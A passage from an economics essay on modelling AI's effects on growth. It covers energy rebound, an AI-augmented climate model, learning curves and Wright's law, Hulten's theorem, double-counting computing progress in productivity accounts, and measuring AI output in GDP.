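Rebound is the extra use that results when efficiency makes something cheaper to use. Suppose again that chips become 40% more efficient and nothing else changes. Computing gets 2% cheaper, and with the price response that Kim and colleagues assume, people use 1.4% more of it. Electricity use still falls by 28%.

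However, new chips are also cheaper per operation. If the cost of computing falls by a third, as in the calculation above, the same price response raises the amount of computing by 32%, and electricity use falls by only 6%. If buyers respond a little more strongly, raising demand by more than about 0.85% for each 1% fall in price, electricity use rises. Kim and colleagues found that changing the price response moved electricity use by no more than 5%, but they held efficiency fixed in that test, so the result is weak evidence about rebound.

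Data centres built for AI used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, according to the IEA, despite the tenfold fall in energy per task. If that fall had applied to all AI work, people would have been running 15 times as many tasks. More likely, the number of tasks grew by less and people also moved to ones that use more energy, since generating a video can take hundreds or thousands of times as much as a short text reply. The IEA attributes part of the growth to the Jevons paradox, in which efficiency increases total use. (In 1865, the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that better steam engines had made Britain burn more coal.) But this effect doesn't account for all of the growth. People also use AI more because it has become more capable, and companies build data centres for customers they don't have yet.

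### AI in a climate model

Rebound can also work through the whole economy, if AI makes people richer and they spend the money on things that use energy. Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, study this by adding AI to DICE, a model of growth and climate change that Nordhaus originally developed. In their version, investment in AI raises both TFP growth and capital's share of income:

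growth of A = g + θ × (extra AI output) × A^(−β)

The exogenous rate g is DICE's own forecast. Extra AI output means output beyond the amount already implicit in that forecast, θ is its effect on growth, and β makes further gains harder as technology advances. Emissions from industry are

emissions = (1 − Ω) × (σ₁ × ordinary capital + σ₂ × AI capital)

before any costly abatement. Ω is the fraction that people avoid by using AI, for example to run equipment more efficiently. σ₁ and σ₂ are emissions per dollar of capital, with σ₂ the higher because data centres use so much power. Both fall along exogenous paths.

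These paths combine efficient equipment with cleaner electricity, and they affect only emissions. A fall in σ₂ doesn't make computing cheaper, and it raises output only by reducing climate damage. It therefore plays a different role from η in a growth model, although a modeller might justify both with the same data on chips.

Ye and colleagues consider one scenario in which AI raises growth about as much as earlier information technology did, and another in which it resembles an industrial revolution. They chose the parameters to produce the growth rates in the first row of the table, so those rates are assumptions.

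| In 2100 | DICE without AI | Like earlier IT | Like an industrial revolution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Growth in output per person | 1.8% | 2.1% | 4.1% |
| Annual emissions (billion tonnes of CO₂) | 61.8 | 76.2 | 111.1 |
| Extra warming | – | 0.1°C | 0.8°C |

In the milder scenario, computing adds 9.9 billion tonnes to annual emissions by 2100, and growth in the rest of the economy adds 12.8 billion. In the more severe scenario, computing adds 40.4 billion and the rest of the economy 21.2 billion. Using AI to save energy offsets only part of these increases. To offset them fully, AI would have to lower the carbon intensity of the whole economy by 28% in the milder scenario and 90% in the more severe one.

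All these figures assume very weak climate policy, with a carbon price that starts at $6 a tonne in 2020 and rises by 2.5% a year. At that price, climate costs cancel about 20% of AI's economic gains in the milder scenario and 25% in the other. An optimal carbon tax would reduce those shares to about 4% and 1%, respectively.

The exogenous decline in σ₂ matters most in the industrial-revolution case, where AI capital grows very large. In the milder case, uncertainty about how much energy AI helps people save has a larger effect on temperature.

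The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* estimates a much smaller effect, with AI-driven growth raising world energy demand by 1% to 4% in 2035. Its date is much earlier, but its method also differs. The IEA expects the extra growth to come mainly from knowledge-based services in rich countries, where energy use rises less with output. Ye and colleagues give all ordinary capital the same emissions per dollar, so in their model a new law office pollutes as much as a steel mill of equal value. They also assume that σ₁ and σ₂ fall equally fast whether the economy grows by 2.1% or 4.1% a year. A faster-growing economy would replace its old equipment sooner and could afford more research into clean energy, so the emissions in their industrial-revolution case are probably too high.

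## Learning curves

Modellers also justify a fixed rate of technical progress by pointing out that producers get better with practice. Unlike a trend in chip prices, this explains why costs fall. But practice depends on how much is produced, which is endogenous in most growth models, so a learning curve is an awkward basis for a rate that nothing in the model can change.

### Wright's law

In 1936 Theodore Wright, who later ran American aircraft production during the Second World War, proposed that the cost of building an aeroplane falls with the number already built:

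c = c₀ x^(−b)

Here c is the cost of one unit, x is cumulative output (the number of units ever made), and c₀ is the cost of the first unit. Doubling x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so each doubling lowers the cost by the same percentage, 1 − 2^(−b). Economists call this percentage the learning rate.

Wright's own figure was about 20%, which makes b about 0.32. If the first plane costs $1 million, the second costs $800,000, the fourth $640,000 and the eighth $512,000. After ten doublings, the factory builds roughly its thousandth plane at about a tenth of the original cost. Another ten doublings would lower the cost by the same proportion, but would bring the total number of planes built to about a million.

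According to *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016), Wright considered only improvements in manufacturing a fixed design. People now apply his law to entire industries over decades, during which the product changes many times. They also apply it to industries that don't exist yet. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026), for example, uses it to project the cost of fusion plant parts such as magnet modules.

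### How practice becomes a yearly rate

Wright's law contains no dates. To get a rate of progress per year, a modeller has to add an assumption about output. The usual one is that cumulative output grows at a constant rate r, so that x = x₀ e^(rt). Substituting this into Wright's law gives

c = c₀ x₀^(−b) × e^(−brt)

Cost therefore falls at the constant rate b × r. If b is 0.32 and cumulative output grows by 30% a year, compounding continuously, cost falls by about 10% a year. Equivalently, cumulative output doubles every 2.3 years, and each doubling cuts cost by 20%. If the product is a machine, the modeller can replace the learning curve with investment-specific progress of about 10% a year.

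Cost falls at a constant rate only as long as output keeps growing. Suppose an industry's annual output has long grown at 30% a year and then levels off. By then the industry has produced about 3.3 times its current annual output in total. Ten more years at the same level would quadruple that total, which is two doublings, so cost would fall by 36%, compared with 62% if output had kept growing. A further 36% fall would take 40 years.

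Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979 that when output grows exponentially, nobody can tell from the data whether costs fall because of experience or because of time. If costs fall at a constant rate m and cumulative output grows at a constant rate r, a plot of cost against cumulative output follows Wright's law exactly, with b = m/r, even if experience has no effect on cost.

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimated all three quantities separately for 51 technologies and found that Sahal's formula holds well. The table gives some of their estimates, with learning rates calculated from the exponents and annual rates continuously compounded.

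| Technology | Growth in cumulative output | Fall in cost | Exponent b | Learning rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transistors | 58% | 50% | 0.85 | 44% |
| DRAM (computer memory) | 63% | 45% | 0.68 | 38% |
| Solar modules | 32% | 12% | 0.38 | 23% |
| Wind turbines | 36% | 4% | 0.07 | 5% |
| Milk | 0.7% | 2% | 2.59 | 83% |

Milk, whose series measures performance instead of cost, has an absurd exponent. It implies that dairy farmers become several times better each time cumulative world milk production doubles. Farming improved by 2% a year for many reasons while cumulative output hardly grew, so dividing the first rate by the second gives a very large number. The exponents in the other rows look sensible, but they come from the same division.

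Booms and slumps in production mostly don't help to separate the effect of experience from the effect of time, because cumulative output adds up every past year, which smooths out the fluctuations and leaves something close to a steady time trend. Lafond and colleagues show that if production grows by about 30% a year with random ups and downs, the growth rate of cumulative output has only about 15% of the variance of the growth rate of production.

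### Forecasting tests

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected cost and production data for 62 technologies, from beer to transistors, covering 10 to 39 years each. For every possible date, they fitted a formula to the data from before that date and compared its forecasts with what happened next. This gave them 37,745 forecast errors.

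"Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress" starts with six formulas for predicting a technology's cost. A generalised Moore's law makes cost depend only on time. Wright's law makes it depend on cumulative output, and a variant uses cumulative output up to the previous year. Another formula uses annual output, to represent economies of scale, and the last two combine these variables. Wright's law forecast best, but the time trend was not far behind. In the fitted error model, a typical forecast from any of the formulas was wrong by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and about 3 after twenty.

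Wright's law had an advantage in this comparison because its forecasts used actual cumulative output, which a real forecaster would have to guess. The formula that included both time and cumulative output fitted past data well but forecast so erratically that Nagy and colleagues dropped it. Such erratic forecasts are what one would expect if the data can't separate the two influences. Forecasts based on annual output alone did worse at short horizons, which suggests some learning beyond economies of scale.

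If time works nearly as well as experience, a forecaster might as well use time. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied how wrong such forecasts are likely to be. In their model the logarithm of cost falls by a constant amount each year, plus a random shock that never wears off. The variance of the forecast error after τ years is then approximately

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

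where K is the typical size of a yearly shock and m is the number of past yearly changes the forecaster has seen. The τ term represents new shocks piling up. The τ²/m term represents error in the estimated trend, and it dominates when the forecast looks further ahead than the data look back.

They tested the formula on 6,391 forecasts, each made from only five year-to-year changes, and the errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts. But the errors were about twice as large as it implies, because good and bad years tend to come in runs, so they added a correction. For solar modules, whose price had fallen by about 10% a year, the corrected formula gave a 5% chance that the price in 2030 would be higher than in 2013.

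Epoch AI reports that performance per dollar for AI chips grows 49% a year, which gives a central forecast of a 54-fold gain over ten years. If progress in these chips is about as volatile as it was in transistors, DRAM and hard disks, and the forecaster has nine years of data, the same method gives about a one in three chance that the true gain will fall outside the range from 9-fold to 340-fold. Modelling the growth rate as a constant 49% a year ignores this uncertainty.

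The choice of technologies also makes the results of these tests look better. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and discarded 13 that had not clearly improved, including crude oil, maize and nuclear electricity. The price of coal has had no long-run trend in 150 years, and American nuclear power became two or three times more expensive as the industry built more of it. Most of the data come from published studies of learning curves, and researchers are more likely to draw one for a product whose cost is falling. So the tests are good evidence that established trends tend to continue, but weaker evidence that a new technology will have such a trend.

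### Nordhaus's objection

This matters little for forecasting if output keeps growing as before, but it matters a great deal for predicting what would happen if output grew faster or slower, as it might in a model of AI. Nordhaus (2014) argues in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change* that estimated learning rates are generally too high for such predictions.

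His argument needs only two equations. Let h be the rate at which costs would fall without any learning. Costs then fall at a total rate of

m = h + b × r

Lower prices also lead people to buy more. If demand would grow at a rate z at constant prices, and each 1% price cut raises it by ε%, output grows at

r = z + ε × m

An economist who ignores h and divides m by r gets

apparent exponent = b + h/r

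The estimate of b is too high by h/r, so the error is largest for products whose output grows slowly, such as milk. Suppose that the true b is 0.15 (a learning rate of 10%), that costs would fall by 5% a year without any learning, that ε is one, and that demand would grow by 20.5% a year at constant prices. Output then grows by 30% a year and costs fall by 9.5%. The apparent exponent is 0.32 and the apparent learning rate is 20%, twice the true one. These are almost exactly the numbers in the earlier example, which assumed that learning explained the whole fall in costs.

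If a subsidy now doubled output growth to 60% a year, the economist would expect costs to fall by 19% a year, but they would fall by 14%.

The second equation creates a separate problem, because a chance fall in cost raises sales and therefore cumulative output. Experience and cost then move together even if only cost affects experience. In simulations, the economist Peter Thompson found an apparent learning effect in artificial data in which experience had no effect on cost.

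Nordhaus was worried that overestimated learning rates would distort climate policy. In models that find the cheapest mix of energy technologies, production today counts as an investment in lower future costs, so the result favours whichever technology has the highest learning rate, even if the estimate of that rate is too high.

Nordhaus uses "exogenous" in a broader sense than growth theorists do. His h covers every source of falling costs except learning within the industry, so it includes research spending, economies of scale and ideas borrowed from other industries. Research spending may well respond to the economy. A modeller who accepts his objection and moves half of the progress from b to h has therefore shown only that this half doesn't depend on cumulative output, not that it is exogenous in a growth model.

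### American war production

Separating learning from other causes of falling costs requires an industry whose output did not depend on its costs and did not grow exponentially. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, found one in the American arms industry of the Second World War. The government bought what the armed forces needed, and a review board set up by the War Department in 1943 noted that "the criterion is not low costs but victory". Production rose sharply, levelled off and then fell, so time and cumulative output did not move in step.

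Monthly production of Ford's M-20 armoured car peaked at 400 in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring, but the hours of labour needed per car kept falling. That is what one would expect if costs depend on how many cars a factory has built in total rather than how many it is building now.

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer used three datasets: monthly labour hours for aircraft, ships and vehicles; early and late unit costs for individual products; and contract price indices across branches of the War Department. For each, they estimated how much costs fell with cumulative output, first without a time trend and then with a steady one. The learning rates below are calculated from the exponents they estimated.

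| Data | Number of series | Learning rate, ignoring time | Learning rate, allowing for time | Share of cost decline due to time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labour hours | 152 | 16% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs | 523 | 7% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 7 of 10 | 12% | 7% | 54% |

This table partly supports both sides of the argument. Learning rates fall when one allows for time, as Nordhaus said they would, and they fall by more than 40% for unit costs and contract prices, but they do not fall to zero. The published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), concludes that experience and exogenous progress mattered "in roughly similar proportions".

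The estimates are also steadier than Nordhaus's. Adding a time trend to his peacetime data changed some exponents more than tenfold, but in the labour data it hardly changed most of the exponents for individual products. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer attribute the difference to his data, in which output grew almost exponentially.

The result is weakest for contract prices. With only seven series, the learning effect is not statistically significant once time is included, unless one also controls for monthly production. It disappears if each branch has its own time trend. The estimates also depend on guesses about how much experience firms had before the war. Under other plausible guesses, the share due to time rises to as much as 70%.

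Another problem is that wartime factories acquired a lot of new machinery. An earlier study of Liberty ships, the cargo vessels that American yards mass-produced during the war, found that most of the apparent learning came from extra capital. The labour data can't rule this out, because they count only hours of work. They also imply that time alone lowered labour per unit by about a quarter each year, which is far too fast for ordinary background progress, so part of the "exogenous" half is probably due to the war effort itself.

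It is also unclear how well the result applies to peacetime. The factories mostly built fixed designs, as in Wright's original study, whereas the learning curves for chips and solar panels span many designs. I don't expect the half-and-half split to hold for every technology, but it is the best available evidence that neither extreme is right.

### Other replies to Nordhaus

Some economists defend learning curves without assuming that production workers learn from practice. Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen studied a large chemical producer and found that costs followed experience most closely for products whose production process the firm had researched. Their explanation was that firms which have sold a lot expect to sell a lot more, which makes research into cheaper production more profitable. If so, more output does lower costs, and b is still useful. But a temporary boom would have less effect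 than a lasting one, since it would not change what firms expect to sell.

Another option is to give research its own term in the formula, which makes it a two-factor curve. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) describes these curves but notes that most people still use the one-factor version because they lack data on research. More data might not help with AI chips, because research spending and output have both grown so quickly that separating their effects would be as hard as separating the effect of output from that of time.

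Some evidence also counts against production experience as the cause of improvement. Funk and Magee found that some technologies improved substantially before anyone sold them commercially, when there was little production to learn from.

### Memory chips and AI chips

Semiconductors have some of the steepest learning curves on record, but it is doubtful how much of the slope comes from learning. Irwin and Klenow (1994) found that DRAM makers learned a great deal from the output of other firms, including foreign ones, so the relevant measure of experience is closer to the world's cumulative output than to one company's. They also found that experience carried over from one generation of chip to the next in only two of seven cases. If a factory starts almost from scratch with each generation, its experience can't explain most of a price decline that lasted 37 years. New designs and new manufacturing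 equipment are more likely causes.

According to Epoch AI's figures, the performance per dollar of AI chips rose 2.5-fold from 2023 to 2025, while the computing power sold per quarter rose fortyfold. If cumulative output grew as fast as sales, it doubled 5.3 times, which implies a learning rate of 16%. The learning rate is 25% if calculated instead from the fitted trend in performance per dollar, 49% a year, and the 2.6-fold annual growth in compute capacity from Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

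Neither number is good evidence of learning, partly because of how one has to measure output. Computing power sold equals spending multiplied by performance per dollar, so when chips get better, both cumulative output and performance per dollar rise by construction. If spending were constant, any steady improvement would give an exponent of one and a learning rate of 50%. The same applies to DRAM if one counts output in bits.

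The timing doesn't fit a learning curve either. Companies' purchases of computing power were already growing rapidly before Nvidia's Blackwell generation, but performance per dollar improved slowly until they switched to it. A new product explains this better than gradually accumulated experience, though experience with earlier chips may have helped Nvidia and its suppliers make Blackwell.

Researchers are still comparing Wright's law with time trends for renewable energy. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) compares three versions of Wright's law with a time trend. One version uses the world's cumulative output, and two use each country's own. The paper rejects the version in which every country has its own learning exponent. The choice between global and national output matters to a modeller because a country that installs more solar panels has much more influence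 over its own cumulative output than over the world's.

### When a learning curve supports a fixed rate

A modeller can turn a learning curve into an exogenous rate of progress if the growth of output is also exogenous. Restrepo's model comes close, since it sets the path of total compute in advance. If compute grows at a constant rate r, so does cumulative output, and the cost of computing falls at the constant rate b × r, where b is the learning exponent. But a modeller who then assumes slower growth in compute has to lower the rate of progress too.

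In Hanson's model, by contrast, growth in the stock of computers jumps from 39% to 80% a year once they can replace workers. The computers never wear out, so the stock equals their cumulative output. Their price falls by 35% a year both before and after this transition. This constant rate makes sense if the price falls for reasons unrelated to production, but if it falls because of learning, it should fall about twice as fast after the transition.

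The difference is just as large when growth slows. Spending on AI chips grew by about 170% a year from 2023 to 2025. Suppose it now grows by only 20% a year.

| Cause of past progress in chips | Gain in performance per dollar over the next ten years |
| --- | --- |
| Time alone | 28-fold |
| Half time, half experience | 10-fold |
| Experience alone | 3-fold |

All three rows reproduce the same past gains. The middle row uses the split from the war study, which is only a rough guess for a product so different from aircraft. A modeller who extrapolates the past rate is choosing the first row, and if she also lets investment in chips slow down, she can't cite learning curves to support that rate.

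## From cheaper computing to economy-wide productivity

A model with a single technology term needs one rate of progress for the whole economy, but the evidence on chips, energy and learning covers particular industries. Economists combine industry rates into an economy-wide rate by weighting each industry's progress by its size. This method works well for small changes. Applied carelessly to computing, however, it gives a rate as high as all measured productivity growth in the United States.

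### Hulten's theorem

Suppose GDP is $1,000 billion and power companies sell $50 billion of electricity. They find a way to generate the same electricity with 1% less of everything they use. If their prices just cover their costs, this frees fuel, labour and equipment worth $0.5 billion, which other firms can use to make something else. GDP rises by 0.05%, which is the industry's 1% gain multiplied by its sales as a fraction of GDP.

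Charles Hulten proved in 1978 that the same rule holds in any competitive economy, however complicated the links between industries, as long as the changes are small:

growth of TFP = sum over industries of (industry's sales / GDP) × growth of industry's TFP

Economists call the ratio of an industry's sales to GDP its Domar weight. The weights add up to more than one, because a baker's sales include the price of flour that a miller has already sold. Counting the flour twice is correct here. If millers and bakers both become 1% more productive, bread gets cheaper both because flour costs less and because bakers need fewer inputs per loaf.

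Some statistics measure an industry's productivity against its value added, meaning its sales minus what it buys from other firms. If the power companies buy $20 billion of fuel, their value added is $30 billion, and the same saving of $0.5 billion is a gain of 1.7% instead of 1%. The weight is then 3% instead of 5%, and the effect on GDP is still 0.05%. A modeller who combines a sales weight with productivity growth measured against value added will overstate the effect.

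Economists usually apply the theorem to AI at the level of tasks. The productivity gain is the share of tasks affected times the average cost saving on them (梁, 2026, *谁想体验一把集体失业？*). If AI cuts costs by 13% in tasks that make up 5% of the economy, for example, productivity rises by 0.65%. Daron Acemoglu used this method to forecast that AI would raise TFP by no more than 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel forecast 0.7 points a year. According to the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, the two forecasts use the same formula and differ only in their inputs.

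### A naive estimate for computers

About 3% of income in American private business goes to computers, and the performance that a dollar buys in AI chips grows by 49% a year. Growth rates add up properly only in logarithms, so the calculation uses the natural logarithm of 1.49, which is 0.40. Multiplying this by the 3% share gives 1.2 percentage points of productivity growth a year.

Jones and Tonetti estimate that TFP in American private business grew 1.2% a year from 1950 to 2023. If the naive estimate were right for that period, nothing else invented in those years, including antibiotics and container shipping, would have contributed to that growth.

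The main error is that the two numbers cover different machines. The 3% covers all information technology, including office laptops and the computers behind shop tills, few of which contain an AI chip. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates that the AI computing done in the United States was worth $37 billion at rental prices in 2023, or about 0.13% of GDP, and $219 billion in 2025, or about 0.7%.

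For computers in general, a more suitable rate is about 13% a year. The consumer price index for computers, reproduced on the blog Conversable Economist, fell by three quarters from 2005 to 2018. Relative to other prices, it fell by about 12% a year. Jones and Tonetti find that TFP in computer and electronics manufacturing grew by 12.8% a year from 1987 to 2017.

| What improves | Weight | Yearly gain (logarithm) | Contribution to growth |
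| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All computers, at the rate for AI chips | 3% | 0.40 | 1.2 points |
| All computers, at the rate for computers | 3% | 0.13 | 0.4 points |
| AI computing in 2023 | 0.13% | 0.40 | 0.05 points |
| AI computing in 2025 | 0.7% | 0.40 | 0.3 points |

The second row may be somewhat low, since Nordhaus found that official statistics missed much of the fall in computer prices, but no plausible correction would raise it back to 1.2. The last two rows cover hardware only.

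### Large gains

Hulten's theorem treats the weights as fixed, which is reasonable for a gain of 1% but less so for a gain of 900%. Neely (2026), in *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not*, reports two results from Jones and Tonetti's NBER working paper *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026). Output rises by less than 1% if tasks worth 1% of GDP become ten times more productive, but immediately falls by 68% if those tasks become ten times less productive.

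Hulten's theorem would give a change in output of about 2.3% for either a tenfold improvement or a tenfold decline (1% times the natural logarithm of ten). The difference comes from the elasticity of substitution between tasks. An elasticity of 0.2 reproduces the 68% fall, but it also means that the tenfold improvement raises output by only 0.25%. A mid-2026 draft of Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* also gives an elasticity of 0.2.

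Both figures apply when people and machines stay in their current tasks. If they could move freely between tasks, the gain would be 1.1% and the loss about 6%. Hulten's theorem would still overstate the gain, but by a factor of two instead of nine.

The same assumption matters even more for AI. In the March version of their paper, Jones and Tonetti ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of GDP. With an elasticity of 0.3, output rises by about 19%, because the other two thirds of the economy limit the gain. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) gives the example of inverting matrices, which computers do almost instantly, although someone still has to choose the matrix.

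However, this calculation assumes that the displaced workers stay idle. If they could all move into the remaining work and be as productive as the people and machines already doing it, output would rise by 78%. Accountants, for example, can't all become electricians, at least not quickly, so the true gain is presumably between these two results. Both are finite, whereas a fixed weight implies an infinite gain in output, since a third of an infinite gain is still infinite.

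### Counting better computers twice

Suppose a computer maker sells 100 computers this year, as it did last year, at the same price and with the same staff and materials, but the new computers are twice as fast. Statisticians who adjust for quality record that the price of computing has halved and that the firm has produced the equivalent of 200 old computers. Its inputs haven't changed, so its TFP has doubled.

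If an insurer buys ten of the new computers, the statisticians record an investment equal to 20 old ones, so the insurer's capital grows faster. If the number of policies it handles then rises by as much as one would expect from that much extra capital, its TFP has not changed. The accounts therefore record better computers as productivity growth in the firms that make them and as capital growth in the firms that use them.

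The accounts are right to have both entries, because GDP includes the computers that firms build this year as well as the insurance that older computers help to produce, and both have grown. But a modeller can easily combine the two entries incorrectly, in either of two ways.

The first is to measure computers by their performance and also raise the technology term A because computers are improving. With a 3% income share and a gain of 0.40 in logarithms, the growth of computer capital already adds 1.2 percentage points to annual output growth. Adding another 1.2 points to A counts the same advance twice, for a total of 2.4 points.

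The second mistake is harder to notice. A modeller sets A to grow at the official TFP rate of 0.9% a year and separately lets the price of computers fall, as in Hanson's model. But the 0.9% already includes computer makers' progress, so that progress is counted twice. If these firms account for 2% of value added and their TFP grows by 12.8% a year, they contribute about 0.26 percentage points of the 0.9%. A should therefore grow at the rate left for everything else, a little over 0.6% a year.

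Progress in chips doesn't necessarily show up in the TFP of the country that uses them, because the chips may be made elsewhere. Factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's chips, and their productivity gains are not part of American TFP, though American firms that buy the chips still get more capital for their money.

Errors in price statistics also change which industry is credited with productivity growth. If the statisticians had missed the doubling in speed, they would have recorded too little output for the computer maker and too little capital for the insurer. The insurer's extra policies would then look like a gain in its own TFP. This kind of error is particularly likely for AI that firms rent by the month, because its quality changes faster than official methods can track.

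### American growth since 1950

Jones and Tonetti use official data on output, capital, labour and income shares to estimate that machines have improved faster than people. The data cover private business from 1950 to 2023, and agriculture and four other industries over shorter periods. The calculation for private business uses the task model's production function, F(BK, AL), and has four steps.

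1. Output per worker and labour's share of income imply that the labour term, A, grew by 2.3% a year.
2. Machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. This concentrates the same workforce on fewer tasks, which raises A by 1.7/(1−σ), where σ is the elasticity between tasks. With σ at 0.3, that is 2.4% a year.
3. Subtracting 2.4 from 2.3 leaves −0.1% a year for everything that makes people better at their tasks, plus any general progress that helps people and machines alike.
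4. Since TFP grew by 1.2% a year, machines must account for the other 1.3 points. Capital receives 35% of income, so machines must have improved by 3.6 points a year more than people did (using unrounded figures).

The 3.6 is a minimum, because step 2 assumes the tasks firms automate use as much labour as the average remaining task. If they use more, as Jones and Tonetti think likely, automation explains more of the growth in A and the gap is wider.

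In the January version of their paper, Jones and Tonetti reported that machines had improved at least five percentage points a year faster than people and general technology combined. They lowered that figure to at least three in the March version.

| Version | σ | Gap in private business | TFP growth lost without automation after 1950 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2026 | 0.5 | 6.2 points | 134% |
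| March 2026 | 0.3 | 3.6 points | 87% |
| March, with half as much automation | 0.3 | 0.1 points | – |

The first two rows use nearly the same data, and the change comes from σ. The March version sets σ to 0.3 because Gechert and colleagues prefer that average for capital and labour. Jones and Tonetti regard this as an upper limit for tasks, since firms can also replace labour with capital by automating another task. With σ at 0.2, the same formula gives a gap of just under three points.

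The last row is more worrying. ChatGPT estimated the rate of automation by listing the tasks that each industry needs and judging which ones machines did in each decade. It estimated that machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950. If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, machines improved hardly any faster than people, and the other sources of growth come to 1.1% a year instead of −0.1%. The January version called ChatGPT the "weak link" in its results. Counting tasks is difficult because the answer depends on how finely the work is divided, and there is little evidence against which to check a language model's answers about 1950.

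Other findings are firmer because they don't depend on ChatGPT. For example, computers' share of income rose to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though firms now own far more computing power. Jones and Tonetti read this as evidence that computing complements other inputs.

Computers' share of income has fallen by 30% since 2000, which is less than one might expect given how far their prices dropped. With σ at 0.3 and no new uses for computers, the price drop from 2005 to 2018 alone would have cut the share by about two thirds. Firms probably kept finding new uses for computers, which fits the idea that growth comes from spreading machines to more tasks. Computers may also be easier to substitute for other inputs than a σ of 0.3 implies.

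### A price index for AI chips

Luduvice and Pinheiro (2026), in *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, treat AI hardware as a separate kind of capital and construct a price index for it. They fit an equation that predicts a chip's release price from its performance, its memory and the power it draws, with a separate term for each year. The yearly terms then show how much the price of a chip with given characteristics has changed. (Power draw is an odd measure of quality, since the owner pays for the electricity, but it probably stands in for the size of the chip.)

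By this measure, prices fell by 97% from 2013 to 2024, or about 27% a year. A dollar therefore bought about 38% more each year, compared with 49% more in Epoch AI's series for 2023 to 2025. Korinek and McKelvey's figures imply an even smaller gain of just under 30% a year, because they assume that the rental price of each type of chip stays constant.

The stock of AI capital, measured at constant quality, grew from $15 billion in 2018 to $625 billion in 2024. Luduvice and Pinheiro estimate that AI capital has a weight of about 2.4% in production and an elasticity of substitution of 0.89 with skilled labour and equipment, which makes the inputs mild complements. In their model, halving the price of AI capital eventually raises output by about 1%. If the price falls 27% a year, it halves every 2.2 years. If each halving had the same effect, cheaper AI hardware would add a little under half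 a percentage point to annual growth.

All of this comes from people accumulating more capital. A modeller who raised A because of the half point, while keeping AI capital in the model, would make the first double-counting mistake.

### Growth of 2,000% that GDP hardly shows

Korinek and McKelvey also include software. They start from the electricity that American data centres use, work out how many hours of chip time it could power, and value those hours at rental prices. Then they adjust for quality in two ways.

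For inference, the running of finished AI models, Korinek and McKelvey track the lowest market price for a given level of performance. The price per token falls by 97% a year, but answers become 2.2 times as long each year, so the price of an answer falls by 94% and a dollar buys about 16 times as many answers as a year earlier. For training, they assume that better algorithms cut the computation needed by about two thirds a year. Nobody outside the AI companies knows how they divide their computing between training and inference, so Korinek and McKelvey assume an equal split.

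| AI in the United States | Growth in 2025 |
| --- | --- |
| Spending on computing | 142% |
| Physical computing capacity | 214% |
| Quality-adjusted training | 788% |
| Quality-adjusted inference | 3,754% |
| Quality-adjusted total | 2,271% |

The total rose nearly 24-fold, of which spending accounts for a factor of 2.4. The remaining factor of about ten could be called technical progress, though that figure relies on test scores to measure quality.

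Meanwhile, the American economy grew at an ordinary pace. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, reports a 1.8% annual rate of growth in output per hour in the last quarter of 2025. A measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, which removes the effect of running people and machines harder, grew only 0.2% over the year.

These numbers are compatible, partly because AI is still a small share of the economy. Spending that grows by 142% from a base of 0.3% of GDP adds about 0.4% to total spending, and some of that replaces other purchases. The prices of AI services also fall almost as fast as their quality-adjusted quantity rises, so little of the increase in quantity appears in the industry's revenue.

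Most AI output goes to other firms. When a law firm uses AI to draft contracts, GDP includes the legal services its clients buy but doesn't add the AI separately, because that would count it twice. A tenfold improvement in the AI raises GDP only if the clients get more or better legal work, or if the firm's lawyers have time to do something else.

Users may also gain little from a better AI. As Conversable Economist points out, speed and power can be valuable up to some point but add much less beyond it. For example, someone who asks an AI to correct an email gains nothing from its ability to prove theorems.

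Korinek and McKelvey's figures show that valuing AI output at old prices can greatly overstate its worth. They define "AI GDP" as the value of AI services and training minus inputs such as electricity and labour, and estimate it at $251 billion for 2025. At 2023 prices, the same output would be worth $31 trillion, about as much as American GDP. Nobody would have bought that much AI at 2023 prices, and people use it for so many small jobs now because it has become cheap.

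As an upper bound, Korinek and McKelvey calculate that real GDP growth would have been two percentage points higher in 2024 and four points higher in 2025 if all the quality gains had passed into final output. Even this bound depends heavily on the prices used. The growth of AI GDP in 2025 would add about 9% to American GDP at 2024 prices, but less than 1% at 2025 prices. The standard index averages the two, which works well when they are close, but here they differ by a factor of more than ten.

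Statisticians had a similar debate over the internet. Korinek and McKelvey accept the conclusion that official figures missed some of the internet's value, but too little to explain the productivity slowdown. They expect AI to be different eventually, because it could replace workers instead of only helping them. Its price would then depend on the wages it competes with and might fall more slowly, in which case the growth in AI output would start to show up in GDP.

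### A range for the neutral rate

The right value for g, the growth rate of the neutral term, depends on what else the model contains.

| What the model represents separately | Reasonable neutral rate |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing, so A includes all progress | 1% to 2% a year |
| Falling computer prices | 0.6% to 1% |
| Better machines and automation | 0% to 1% |

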